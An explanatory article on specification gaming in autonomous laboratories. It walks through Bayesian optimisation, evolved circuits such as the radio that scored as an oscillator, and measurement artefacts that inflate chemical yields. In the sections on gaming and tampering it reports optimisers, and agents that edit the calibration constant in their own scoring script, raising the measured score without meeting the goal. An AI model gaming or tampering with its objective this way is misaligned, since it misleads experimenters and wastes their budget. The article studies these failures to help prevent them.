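# Specification gaming in autonomous laboratories: when the measured result improves and the experiment does not

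## What does an autonomous laboratory optimise, and how can that differ from its purpose?

In an autonomous laboratory, which many researchers call a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, automated equipment carries it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. Researchers use these laboratories to look for better catalysts, battery electrolytes, thin films and reaction conditions, usually among more combinations than a person could test by hand. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces the design to Eve, a robot for early drug discovery that its builders reported in 2015. A better-known successor, the A-Lab in Berkeley, makes inorganic powders. Its 2023 paper on new materials later needed a correction (Scientific American, *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*). Maffettone, Friederich and colleagues (2023), in *What is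 missing in autonomous discovery*, distinguish these laboratories from high-throughput experimentation, where robots may run thousands of experiments but people often design all of them.

The optimiser, the software that chooses each run, may be a statistical method, an evolutionary algorithm or a language-model agent. After each run it receives a number, the measured objective, and it chooses later runs to raise that number. The experimenters' intended goal is broader. They want a compound they can isolate, at a cost they can afford, from a process that does not damage the equipment or harm people nearby. Much of this goal is never written down. In most campaigns the number and the goal improve together, which is why the method works, but problems arise when only the number improves.

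### One turn of the loop

Pilon, Savino and colleagues built RoboChem-Flex, a recent and fairly typical machine, from 3D-printed parts and cheap microcontrollers (*A flexible and affordable self-driving laboratory for automated reaction optimization*, 2026). It pushes small plugs of reaction mixture through tubing, with one set of conditions per plug.

In the first of their six case studies, the chemists wanted to use light to attach a trifluoromethyl group (one carbon and three fluorine atoms) to a ring-shaped molecule called a pyrrole. They let the optimiser vary eight settings, including the concentration, the amounts of the reagents, the light intensity, the choice among five photocatalysts and the residence time (how long the mixture stays in the lit reactor).

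In each turn of the loop, the optimiser, a program called RoBrains, picks a value for each setting. A small robot draws up and mixes the reagents, and a pump sends the plug through the reactor. A benchtop nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrometer records a spectrum of the fluorine nuclei in whatever comes out. Software converts the spectrum into a yield, the percentage of starting material that has become product. RoBrains adds this result to its data and picks the next values.

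A sampling scheme spread the campaign's first 15 runs across the whole range of settings, and the optimiser controlled the next 35. After 13 of those 35, RoBrains had found conditions that gave a 71% yield in two minutes. It used most of the remaining runs to explore other regions and found nothing better. The chemists then repeated the reaction on a larger scale, purified the product and obtained a 70% yield. This second measurement is independent and its likely errors are different, because purification usually removes a by-product that inflates an NMR reading before the product is weighed. The close agreement is good evidence that the measured yield reflected the real yield in this campaign.

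### How Bayesian optimisation picks the next experiment

RoBrains uses Bayesian optimisation, which Maffettone and colleagues call the most widely used decision method in the field. Before it can start, people have to define the design space (what may vary), the constraints (what is off limits) and the objective (what counts as success), as Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*. The method then repeats a cycle of two steps.

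The first step is to fit a model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. A Gaussian process can be pictured as all the reasonably smooth curves that pass close to the measured points. The curves bunch together near those points and fan out in untested regions. At any untested condition, the average height of the curves is the model's prediction, μ, and their spread is its uncertainty, σ. This relies on the assumption that similar conditions give similar results, and a parameter called the length scale sets how far apart two conditions can be and still count as similar.

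The second step turns prediction and uncertainty into a decision, by means of a formula called an acquisition function. In the trifluoromethylation campaign it was the upper confidence bound, which in its common form ranks each candidate by

μ + β × σ

where β sets how much credit a condition earns for being unknown. Take two invented candidates. Condition A has a predicted yield of 70% with an uncertainty of 2 points; condition B has 60% with an uncertainty of 10. If β is 0.5, A scores 71 and B scores 65, so the laboratory runs A and refines what already looks good. If β is 2, A scores 74 and B scores 80, and the laboratory goes to look at B. RoBrains adjusted β as it went: three similar yields in a row raised it and pushed the search outwards.

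Another common rule, expected improvement, scores a run by how much it would beat the best result so far, averaged over all the outcomes the model considers possible, with any shortfall counted as zero. If the best result so far is 71%, the expected improvement is about 0.4 points for A and 0.7 for B. The rule selects B, even though its predicted result is lower, because the prediction for B is more uncertain.

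The model also has to allow for error in the readings. Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, write each observation as

y = f(x) + ε

where x is the set of conditions, f(x) is the true response of the material and ε is random noise with an average of zero. A method built on this equation copes well with readings that scatter around the truth. It has no term for readings that sit to one side of it.

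### From the goal to the number

Wakabayashi and Otsuka remark that defining the objective sometimes matters more than choosing the algorithm, because Bayesian optimisation can only improve the quantity it is given. They also count the analysis that turns raw data into a score as part of the loop. On this view, four links connect what the chemists want to what RoBrains receives, and each can fail in its own way.

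| Link | In the trifluoromethylation campaign | One way it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | A fast, high-yielding reaction that still works on a larger scale | The chemists leave a requirement unstated, such as easy purification, and no later link can register it. |
| Chosen quantity | Yield and short residence time, weighted 9:1 | A recipe gains yield by consuming much more of a costly reagent, which neither quantity counts. |
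| Instrument signal | Fluorine NMR spectrum | A by-product gives a signal at the same position as the product. |
| Processed number | Yield computed from the spectrum | The software sets the baseline too low and adds background to the area of the peak. |

The breaks in the last column are plausible illustrations. Pilon and colleagues report none of them.

The chosen quantity is often a stand-in for something slower or harder to measure, and a stand-in can work well. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe a self-driving system for growing films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor for high-voltage electronics. The system searched for growth conditions using an optical quantity called the Urbach energy, where a low value suggests few defects. The researchers then grew a film under the conditions the search had found, and atomic-resolution electron microscopy confirmed an ordered crystal. The search had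 not used the microscopy, so the result was independent evidence of the film's quality.

Laboratories differ in how much they process the detector signal before passing it to the optimiser. In another RoboChem-Flex campaign, on an enzyme reaction, the chemists measured the product by liquid chromatography, which separates a mixture and produces a peak for each component. They passed the raw peak areas directly to the optimiser. Pilon and colleagues present this as a strength because it lets the platform work on compounds for which nobody has a pure reference sample. Using raw areas to rank conditions is defensible, since more product gives a larger peak on the same instrument. But the area also depends on how much liquid the instrument injects and on anything else that leaves the column at the same time. Chemists commonly correct for the injection by adding a known amount of another compound,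 an internal standard, but this does not correct for a second substance under the same peak.

In the platform's other campaigns, the yield measured in the loop was well above the isolated yield, though both are valid measures of success. For an alkylation of pyridine, chromatography gave a yield of 58%, and the chemists isolated 42% after scaling up. For a reaction that swaps hydrogen for deuterium, a home-built Raman spectrometer gave 70% (±10 points), and the isolated yield was 52%. For a light-driven ring-forming reaction, the yield fell from above 99% to 80%. Some drop is normal, because purification loses material and a larger reactor behaves differently from a small one, so these gaps are not evidence that the optimiser exploited anything. But a high reading in the loop cannot by itself establish that the purpose has been met, and a modest artefact could go unnoticed because chemists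 expect a gap.

### Specification gaming and its neighbours

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They attribute it to how people specified the task, not to the learning algorithm, which works as designed. Much of the literature calls such behaviour reward hacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses that name only for exploits that a model learns during training, and studies gaming at deployment separately. The distinction matters for language-model agents, which are usually trained before they are used in the laboratory. It hardly applies to a Bayesian optimiser, which fits its model during the experimental campaign.

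*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a stricter definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which a reward function is hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward. Laboratories need the looser test, because a score that rises while the real result stays flat is enough to use up the budget and mislead whoever reads the log.

Random error can look like gaming for a run or two. A lucky reading puts a mediocre condition at the top of the list, and a repeat brings it down. With gaming, the inflated reading persists when the test is repeated, because the conditions themselves produce it. This is why *OPERA* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of language-model agents running optical experiments, counts a rise in score only when it exceeds the variation between repeated tests.

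An ordinary software fault differs from specification gaming because the search does not select for the error. If a script reports every yield 5 points too high, the conditions are still ranked correctly and the optimiser still finds the best ones. If the script crashes, the search stops. A fault can lead to gaming when its size depends on the conditions, because the search will then drift towards conditions where the fault raises the reported yield most.

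Reward tampering means changing the mechanism that produces the score, whereas gaming in the narrower sense exploits the score as it stands. Krakovna and colleagues point out that any objective has a physical form somewhere, such as a file on a computer, and that a system acting in the real world may be able to reach it. An agent games the objective if it finds conditions under which a by-product's signal adds to the product's peak, and tampers with it if it edits the calibration constant in the analysis script. RoBrains can vary eight settings in the trifluoromethylation campaign, and the analysis script is not among them. An agent that can write and run code on the laboratory's computer has more opportunity to tamper. Some physical cases would be hard to classify. In one plausible but undocumented case, a run leaves a deposit on a detector window that raises every later reading, which changes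 the scoring mechanism without anyone touching a file.

### Why no intention is needed

The word "gaming" suggests a player with a motive. A small extension of the noise equation shows that the arithmetic of selection is enough. Let the reading contain a measurement artefact, b(x), a systematic contribution that does not come from the quantity of interest and that varies with the conditions:

y = f(x) + b(x) + ε

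The model receives only y, so it learns the sum f + b and cannot separate the two terms. Suppose condition C has a true yield of 71% and no artefact, while condition D has a true yield of 55% but produces a by-product that adds 20 points to the reading. D reads 75% and becomes the best result so far. The model raises its predictions for conditions near D, and the acquisition function selects more runs there. A worse condition scores higher than a better one whenever the difference between their artefacts is larger than the difference between their true values, which here are 20 and 16 points. D is then a false optimum, meaning a condition that scores best on the measured objective but not on the intended goal.

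Repeating the measurement at D makes the false optimum look more secure, because the repeats all come back near 75% and the model's uncertainty shrinks. Wakabayashi and Otsuka note that an optimiser may propose such repeats, which help to estimate noise and to confirm an apparent optimum. Modelling the noise more accurately does not help either. In the deuterium campaign, Pilon and colleagues measured how the error of their cheap spectrometer changed with concentration and built this into the model. This is a sensible guard against being misled by scatter, since the model then accounts for how wide the scatter is at each condition, but it does not change the average reading.

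The physical world does not set out to deceive, as a rival in business or war might, and King argues that this is partly why science suits AI. But this offers less protection than it seems to, because a detector responds to whatever reaches it. A chemist who tries a few conditions may never come across the one where a by-product mimics the product, whereas an optimiser that concentrates its runs wherever readings are high will find it more often than chance would. Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once it becomes a target, applies even without an adversary.

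### Artefacts, omitted costs and unsafe conditions

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand anecdotes, sorts unwanted behaviour into two overlapping kinds: exploiting a flawed score, and breaking limits that developers thought the environment imposed. In a laboratory, it helps to divide flawed scores further into bad readings and incomplete objectives, because the two call for different remedies. This gives three ways in which the measured result can differ from the experiment's purpose.

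Measurement artefacts are the gap in the example of condition D. The objective names the right quantity, and the reading misreports it.

Sometimes the measurement is accurate but the objective omits a cost. The trifluoromethylation campaign, run on real equipment, is a mild example. Its score counted only yield and time, and the winning recipe used 3.5 molecules of trifluoroacetic anhydride for every molecule of pyrrole, the most that the chemists had allowed. An excess of one reagent is routine in synthesis, so they may well have been content with that, in which case nothing was gamed. If the reagent had been scarce, though, the score would still not have penalised using it up. Laboratories can include more than one objective, either by weighting them into a single score or by mapping the best available trade-offs and leaving the choice to a person. Both approaches cover only the costs that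 somebody thought to list, but Maffettone and colleagues see an advantage in the mapping because nobody has to fix the weights in advance.

Unsafe conditions can arise even when the measurement is accurate and the objective seems complete, if reaching a high score involves a temperature, pressure or mixture that the experimenters would have refused. Wakabayashi and Otsuka recommend entering a known damage threshold as a hard constraint, which removes those conditions from the search, and using softer penalties for regions that merely look unpromising. In the deuterium campaign, the best conditions lay at the upper edge of the permitted range, and Pilon and colleagues suggested that stronger light or a longer reaction might do better still. The edge was harmless in that case. But a search whose score keeps rising towards a limit will end at that limit, and a precaution that chemists observe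 from habit will not change where it ends unless someone enters it into the software.

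## What did the first automated searches on real hardware exploit?

Some of the earliest well-documented cases of a search gaming a physical measurement come from electronics. Around the turn of the century, researchers at the University of Sussex and at Bell Labs used evolutionary algorithms to design circuits on real hardware. Nobody called these set-ups autonomous laboratories, but they ran the same loop as RoboChem-Flex, with circuits in place of reaction mixtures. The researchers could unplug things one at a time and see what stopped working, which is harder to do with a chemical reaction.

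### Evolving a circuit

An evolutionary algorithm describes each candidate circuit as a string of ones and zeros. It starts with a population of random strings, often about fifty, and scores each with a formula called the fitness function. High-scoring strings get more offspring, which the algorithm makes by mixing two parents and flipping a few digits at random. It repeats the scoring and breeding for hundreds or thousands of generations.

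*The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998) describes a board built for such experiments. It holds about 1,500 electronic switches, and the experimenter plugs in transistors or other components. Each digit in the string can stand for one switch, open or closed, so every string specifies a circuit that a computer can connect almost instantly. The computer then measures what the circuit does.

Many researchers scored their candidates in simulation instead. A simulated circuit has only the properties a programmer gave it, while a real one also has stray capacitance, slight differences between components, ripples in its power supply and other influences from the room, any of which can raise its score. Layzell saw this as an advantage, and one of his first runs supports this view. He started the search from a poor design for a NOT gate, a circuit whose output is low when its input is high and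 vice versa. Over 470 generations the score tripled, mainly because the search connected every spare path to the ground line. Each closed switch has a small resistance, and several in parallel have a smaller one, which the gate needed. The gate did work better, although nobody had meant the switches to serve as components.

### The oscillator that was a radio

An oscillator produces a steady, repeating signal. Engineers usually set its frequency with a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator without one (Bird and Layzell, 2002, *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*). The algorithm could wire up ten transistors, and the target was 25 kHz, or 25,000 cycles per second.

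For each candidate, the computer set the switches, waited 5 milliseconds for the measuring electronics to settle, and took 20 samples at intervals of 100 microseconds. The whole measurement lasted 2 milliseconds. The scoring that Bird and Layzell describe can be reconstructed as

score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|), if f is above 60 Hz

score = a, if f is 60 Hz or below

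where a is the average amplitude (size) of the output signal, f is its average frequency, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of the 20 frequency readings. The constant k converts a frequency into a voltage. The ratio f_min / f_max is 1 for a perfectly steady signal and smaller for one that drifts. The last bracket is largest when the frequency is exactly on target.

Ten of the 20 runs produced a real oscillator, within 1% of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope, which plots voltage over time, showed only a 10 to 50 millivolt signal with a rapidly changing frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were probably amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs. The signals stayed stable for the 2 milliseconds used for scoring, so the circuits scored as if they were oscillating.

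The physical evidence supports this reading. A radio needs an aerial and a very sensitive input, and copper tracks on the board connected to an open switch gave the circuits both. Holding a hand near one of the circuits that did not oscillate often raised its output voltage, which fell again if the person was earthed. Bird and Layzell do not report the decisive test of switching off the PCs to see whether the signal disappeared.

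The researchers had already blocked two false signals. Mains wiring in Britain hums at 50 Hz, and a circuit could pick up the hum without oscillating, so the formula gave no credit for frequencies up to 60 Hz. They had also put a frequency-to-voltage converter between the board and the computer to prevent aliasing, an error that makes a fast signal look like a slow one.

The radio resulted from a term that Layzell had added to the scoring formula to make the search work. In preliminary runs he had rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of actual oscillation. Transistors wired at random almost never oscillate, which left the algorithm next to nothing to select, so he began rewarding output amplitude even when the output was only noise. This got the search started by favouring amplifiers, but an amplifier with a sensitive input also amplifies radio signals from the air. If a signal's frequency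 is near the target, the second part of the formula raises the score further.

The converter gave 3 volts at the target frequency, so the frequency part of the score had a maximum of 3 if the formula used volts. In an invented example, a real oscillator running steadily at 12.5 kHz with an amplitude of 0.1 volts would score 0.1 + 1.5 = 1.6. A circuit that picked up a 0.03-volt radio signal at 24 kHz, with a steadiness ratio of 0.95, would score 0.03 + 0.95 × 2.88, or about 2.8. The algorithm would give more offspring to the radio, even though it does not oscillate and the real oscillator only needs its frequency adjusted.

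The formula also set no minimum amplitude. The converter responded to any signal above 10 millivolts, and the radio circuits produced 10 to 50 millivolts. A minimum of 100 millivolts would have excluded the radio circuits and kept all ten real oscillators, though a longer search might then have found a stronger amplifier.

### Aliasing

Aliasing occurs when an instrument reads a signal too rarely to track its changes. Suppose a computer reads a voltage 10,000 times a second, once every 0.1 milliseconds, and the experimenter wants a 1 kHz oscillator. The table shows how many cycles a 1 kHz signal and an 11 kHz signal have completed by each reading.

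| Time of reading (ms) | Cycles completed at 1 kHz | Cycles completed at 11 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

The voltage depends only on how far the signal is through its current cycle, which is given by the digits after the decimal point. Those digits are the same in both columns, so the readings are identical and no later processing can tell the two signals apart. To avoid this error, an instrument has to take more than two readings per cycle of the fastest signal present.

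Layzell's computer also took 10,000 readings a second, far too few to follow a 25 kHz wave directly. At that rate, signals at 5, 15, 25 and 35 kHz would all have looked alike. The converter solved this by turning the frequency into a slowly changing voltage before the computer read it.

At Bell Labs, Huelsbergen, Rietman and Slous (1999) evolved oscillators on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic cells and connections software can reconfigure. The search found circuits that gave readings close to the target frequencies. But *Evolving oscillators in silico* reports that they did so by aliasing a harmonic, which means the circuits actually ran at a whole-number multiple of the target, such as 11 kHz for a target of 1 kHz.

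Repeating the measurement would not expose this artefact, just as it would not expose the by-product that inflates a chemical yield, but changing the rate of the readings would. At 8,000 readings a second, the 11 kHz signal in the example would appear at 3 kHz, while a true 1 kHz signal would still appear at 1 kHz. Some users might not mind the error, because equipment that read the circuit at the original rate would get the expected signal, but the circuit would be useless to anyone who needed an oscillator at the stated frequency.

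### Circuits that depended on the workbench

After the run that improved his own design, Layzell evolved a NOT gate from a random start. The computer applied 100 inputs, half high and half low, in random order, and measured the output five times for each. The score rose with the difference between the outputs for low and high inputs. After about 2,500 generations, the search had produced a gate that scored around 133,000 out of a possible 140,000 and behaved almost perfectly on the oscilloscope.

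However, the circuit had no connection to the ground line, and without one it should not have worked. Layzell found that the current was reaching ground through the oscilloscope he was using to watch the output. When he unplugged the oscilloscope, the gate stopped working. He also swapped the transistors for others of the same type and got almost identical scores, so the circuit did not depend on quirks of particular components. Bird and Layzell add that a simulated version worked when a resistance took the place of the oscilloscope, which confirms the explanation.

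Layzell had guarded against a similar shortcut by putting a large resistor on the input, partly to stop circuits from drawing power through it. But he had not thought of the oscilloscope as part of the circuit. It was there so that a person could check the results, and it was not used to calculate the score. Because it was connected during the search, circuits could evolve to rely on it.

Bird and Layzell also describe evolved oscillators that worked until somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Follow-up tests suggest that the circuits did not depend on the iron in the way the NOT gate depended on the oscilloscope. When the researchers set up the circuit again, it oscillated whether the iron was on or off, and failed only if they set the switches in a different order from the original one. The oscillation seems to have depended on some initial condition, perhaps an electric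 charge left by setting the switches in that order, and a tiny disturbance in the power supply was enough to end it. The laboratory had good power supplies and extensive mains filtering, but the circuit was still sensitive to the disturbances that remained. This is a case of fragility, since the circuit did oscillate and nothing suggests that the iron raised its score.

### Thompson's tone discriminator

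The best-known evolved circuit used physics that nobody had planned for and still did what its designer wanted. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a search for a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving a steady high output for one and a steady low output for the other. Many people thought the task impossible. The circuit could use 100 cells in the corner of an FPGA, with no clock or external components to measure time. Each cell responds within a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the tones.

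To score a candidate, the equipment played ten half-second tones in random order, and an electronic integrator added up the output voltage during each. The score was the difference between the average output for the slow tone and the average for the fast one. Both tones are square waves that are high for half the time, so a circuit that merely copies its input to its output should score zero. But the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, which gave copying circuits a small advantage over other early circuits, and the search could not progress beyond them. Thompson corrected the measurements with factors chosen so that a copying circuit would score zero. These factors imply that the integrator read the slow tone about 0.7% higher.

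A measurement error of less than 1% was therefore enough to create a false optimum. An uncorrected search could have become stuck there, because even in the corrected run the best circuit was still mostly copying its input after 220 generations. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit in that run performed the task without visible error. The experiment took two to three weeks, at five seconds per candidate.

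Thompson then worked out which cells mattered by fixing them at a constant value and watching for any change. Only 32 of the 100 were needed. Several of those had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet performance got worse when he fixed them. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Although no engineer would design a circuit this way, this one distinguished the tones and gave steady, correct outputs for many frequencies the search had never tested.

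The circuit depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked perfectly over the 10 °C range that the chip had experienced during the run, but its output began to flicker when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a chilly evening. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and a further 100 generations restored perfect performance.

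These accounts come from the people who ran the experiments and often describe a single circuit, so independent repetition would be valuable. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021) presents an open-source platform for repeating such experiments, with the goal of reproducing the early FPGA results.

### When is an unexpected solution a gamed one?

All of these circuits surprised their makers, and later collections of specification gaming include several of them. A more useful test for gaming than surprise is whether the circuit was doing the task when it was scored. Judging by surprise would wrongly count the parallel switches in Layzell's first gate as gaming.

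| Circuit | Did it do the task during the measurement? | What its score depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved radio | No, it amplified an outside signal | PCs nearby and a 2-millisecond measurement |
| Bell Labs oscillators | No, they ran at a multiple of the target frequency | The rate at which the equipment read the output |
| NOT gate | Yes | An oscilloscope connected to the output |
| Oscillator near the soldering iron | Yes | The order in which the computer set the switches |
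| Tone discriminator | Yes | A narrow temperature range and one area of the chip |

By this test, the radio and the Bell Labs oscillators are specification gaming, but the tone discriminator and the oscillator near the soldering iron are real solutions that work in a narrower range of conditions than a user would want. Thompson argued that nobody could reasonably expect his circuit to work at temperatures it had never been exposed to.

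The NOT gate is harder to classify. It inverted its input, and it showed that Layzell's board could evolve circuits from transistors, as he wanted. But nobody could use a gate that needs a laboratory instrument attached to its output, and the gate did not have to work on its own to score well. If Layzell also wanted a gate that worked on its own, this is a case of gaming.

Whether the circuit succeeded therefore depends on what the experimenters wanted. The radio failed as an oscillator, but Bird and Layzell made it the centrepiece of their paper because they were interested in how new senses evolve, and the search had built a radio sensor that nobody had specified. They knew of only one earlier device that had similarly built its own sensor, an electrochemical "ear" that the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. In a later article, *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*,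 Bird, Layzell and colleagues accept that constraining the search would make the circuits more robust, but point out that it would also rule out discoveries of this kind.

Thompson proposed to reduce fragility by testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only circuits that worked on all of them could score well. He had not yet tried this, but the reasoning is sound for a circuit like his. It would have done much less to prevent gaming. Ten boards in the same room could all have picked up signals from the same PCs, and ten chips read at the same rate could all have shown the same false frequency.

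## How can a measured yield rise when the experiment gets no better?

The yield of a chemical reaction is calculated from raw data, which for organic reactions usually come from a liquid chromatograph with an ultraviolet detector. Several steps between the reaction vial and the final percentage can raise the reported yield even if the reaction makes no more product.

### From a peak to a percentage

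*Dynamic sampling in autonomous process optimization* (Christensen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a machine built at the drug company Merck that shows the usual sequence. The chemists wanted to use a light-driven reaction to attach one bromine atom to a drug building block. If the reaction goes too far, a second bromine atom attaches and forms an unwanted side product.

Every two minutes the robot switches off the lights, takes 5 microlitres of the mixture, dilutes it with 400 microlitres of solvent and injects a little of the diluted sample into the chromatograph. A pump pushes the sample through a column packed with fine particles. Compounds that cling to the particles more strongly take longer to come out. In this method the starting material comes out after 0.99 minutes, the product after 1.27 and the side product after 1.48. Ultraviolet light shines through the liquid at the exit,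 and the detector records a peak as each compound passes.

The height of the signal follows the Beer–Lambert law:

absorbance = a × c × l

where c is the concentration, l is the distance the light travels through the liquid, and a describes how strongly the compound absorbs at the chosen wavelength. The area under a peak is therefore proportional to the amount of compound, but the constant differs from one compound to the next. The software adds up the area inside a time window that the chemists have set for the product.

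Chemists turn this area into a score in several ways. For a calibrated yield, they divide it by the area they would expect if all the starting material had become product. They can also compare it with the peak of an internal standard, a reference compound added to correct for injection volume. Christensen and colleagues used area percent, the product's share of the total peak area. In their earlier experiments, this share had correlated very well with the yield in solution.

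### A by-product under the product peak

If a by-product leaves the column at the same time as the product, its area goes into the same window. Let the by-product absorb r times as strongly, molecule for molecule. A calibrated yield then becomes

reading = product + r × by-product

The table uses invented numbers, with r equal to 3.

| Condition | Product | By-product | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
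| A | 70% | 5% | 70 + 15 = 85% |
| B | 50% | 15% | 50 + 45 = 95% |

The optimiser ranks B first, although A makes more of the product. If r were 2, the measured yield would be 80% for both conditions, so the order reverses only if the by-product absorbs more than twice as strongly as the product. Differences of that size are common. A side reaction that adds a second light-absorbing group to a molecule, or extends a chain of alternating single and double bonds, can change the absorption at a given wavelength several-fold.

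If the by-product forms from the product, each percentage point of product converted lowers the real yield by 1 point but raises the reading by 2, because the reading loses 1 point for the product and gains 3 for the by-product. An optimiser will therefore move towards conditions that push the reaction too far, such as a higher temperature, a longer reaction time, stronger light or more reagent. Up to a point, these changes also raise the real yield, so the campaign log would look like ordinary progress. The error would eventually become obvious when readings passed 100%, but a reading of 95% could be mistaken for a good yield.

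Area percent would work better in this case. If the rest of the material is unreacted and absorbs as strongly as the product, area percent gives 77% for A and 73% for B. Both figures are too high, but they rank A and B correctly.

The example is plausible but undocumented. In the bromination, the overreacted material had its own peak 0.2 minutes after the product's, so pushing the reaction too far lowered the score. Reactions with many by-products offer less protection against counting a by-product as product. *Simultaneous self-optimisation of yield and purity* (Fath, Lau and colleagues, 2021) described research on optimising such reactions autonomously as still at an early stage.

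### Evaporation, carry-over, saturation and solids

Analytical chemists know the next four faults well from ordinary work. An optimiser would plausibly exploit them, but this has not been documented. The figures are again invented.

A vial that loses 10% of its solvent holds the same amount of product in 90% of the volume. The concentration rises by a factor of 1/0.9, so a true yield of 72% is measured as 80%. That result beats a condition with a true yield of 78% and no evaporation. Heat, long reaction times and volatile solvents all increase the loss, and optimisers commonly control all of them. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe schedulers that queue an experiment until the laboratory is ready for it, and a finished sample waiting in an open vial keeps losing solvent.

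Carry-over happens when some of the previous sample stays in the needle or tubing and mixes with the next one. With 5% carry-over, a run with a true yield of 60% measures 64% if it follows a run at 80%. The optimiser doesn't control the washing, but it chooses the order of the runs. Once it has found a good region, it tends to do consecutive runs there, and each adds a little to the next run's measured yield. If it repeats the 80% recipe several times in a row, the repeats consistently measure about 84%. The effect is larger with high concentrations and with thick liquids that are hard to rinse out. Because the error depends on the previous run as well as the current settings, a model given only the current settings cannot represent it fully.

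Detector saturation can also raise the measured yield, though less obviously, because it lowers peaks. At an absorbance of 3, only 0.1% of the light gets through the sample, so even a little stray light reaching the detector by another route lowers the reading noticeably. With 0.1% stray light, a true absorbance of 3 reads about 2.7. If the product's peak saturates, the measured yield is too low and the best conditions become hard to tell apart. If the internal standard's peak saturates, every measured yield is too high, because the software divides by the standard's area. An area that is 10% too small turns a yield of 72% into 80%, just as evaporation does.

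Changing the concentration can raise the measured yield without improving the experiment. *Expanding analytical horizons* (2024) addresses this problem in small self-optimising flow reactors, where the chromatograph has to handle a wide range of concentrations and the Beer–Lambert law may not hold across all of it. The method calibrates the product and the internal standard together over the whole range, so it doesn't assume that the detector's response is linear.

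Solids scatter light away from the detector, and the instrument records the loss as absorption. This mainly affects instruments that shine light through the reaction mixture, since chemists normally filter a sample before it enters a column. If particles divert 20% of the light, the absorbance rises by about 0.1. If a 100% yield corresponds to an absorbance of 1, this adds about 10 percentage points to the measured yield. An optimiser could raise the reading by choosing conditions that leave solids in the mixture, such as a high concentration, a low temperature, a poor solvent or an additive that forms an insoluble salt.

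Solids can also disrupt an experiment before it starts. In the first of four reproducibility tests, Christensen and colleagues used stock mixtures so concentrated that several were slurries. The robot dispensed them inaccurately, and the same recipe reacted at different rates. The chemists reduced the concentrations until everything dissolved, and the later tests agreed very well.

### Material that leaves no peak

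Evaporation doesn't change area percent, because it enlarges every peak by the same factor. But area percent doesn't count material that produces no peak. When product decomposes into something transparent to the detector, or into tar on the wall of the vial, its area is lost from both the product's peak and the total.

A larger-scale run of the bromination suggests the size of this effect. Christensen and colleagues measured a yield of 69% for the product and 13% for the side product, with 5% of the starting material left. Together, these account for 87% of the original starting material. If the three compounds absorbed equally and nothing else gave a peak, the area percent would be 69/87, or 79%, 10 percentage points above the yield.

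A search could widen the gap between area percent and yield. Suppose a harsh condition gives 55% product, leaves 5% as other visible compounds and destroys the remaining 40%. Its area percent is 92%. A gentler condition with 70% product and 30% unreacted starting material scores only 70%, even though the chemist could recover and reuse the starting material. The earlier check of area percent against yield is good evidence for the conditions it covered. But an optimiser is meant to try new conditions, and this search allowed a wider range of acid loadings than the chemists' first screening experiments had. Nothing in the results suggests that the correlation broke down in that wider range.

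### When the sample is taken too early

Many automated batch systems sample every reaction at one fixed time, which can also rank conditions wrongly. The same project produced real data on this problem. Some of the brominations formed product quickly but then destroyed it, while others were slower and more stable.

Christensen and colleagues compare runs 19 and 39 of their first campaign. At four minutes, run 19 had the higher yield. Its product then began to decompose, and by the time both reactions had settled, after 10 and 12 minutes, run 39 had a much higher yield. An optimiser given the four-minute yields would have rated the conditions of run 19 as better and selected similar ones for later runs.

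This did not happen, because the chemists had foreseen the problem. Their system kept sampling until two successive readings differed by no more than the usual scatter, and it passed only the final value to the optimiser. The rule correctly labelled 170 of 184 reaction records from earlier work. The chemists observed the reversal on real equipment, but they did not observe an optimiser gaming the score, which would probably have happened with a simpler design. In that case the chromatograph would have been accurate throughout, but the fixed-time score would have left out the requirement that the product survive until somebody collects it.

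### More product per hour, and more waste

Flow reactors provide a simple example of an unmeasured drawback. Their users often care about space-time yield, the amount of product made per hour for each litre of reactor. In Labmate Online's *Closed Loop Reaction Optimisation*, Mark Ladlow of the equipment maker Uniqsis gives it as an example of an outcome that a closed-loop system can be set to optimise.

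Consider a reaction in which a fixed fraction of the remaining starting material turns into product each minute, with no side reactions. After a residence time t, the yield is

yield = 1 − e^(−kt)

where k sets the speed of the reaction. A faster flow shortens t, so each portion of liquid reacts less completely, but more portions pass through per hour. The table shows the result for an invented reaction with k = 0.5 per minute, in a 10-millilitre reactor with 1 mole of starting material per litre of feed.

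| Residence time | Yield | Product per hour | Unreacted material per mmol of product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 60 mmol | 0.01 mmol |
| 2 minutes | 63% | 190 mmol | 0.6 mmol |
| 1 minute | 39% | 236 mmol | 1.5 mmol |

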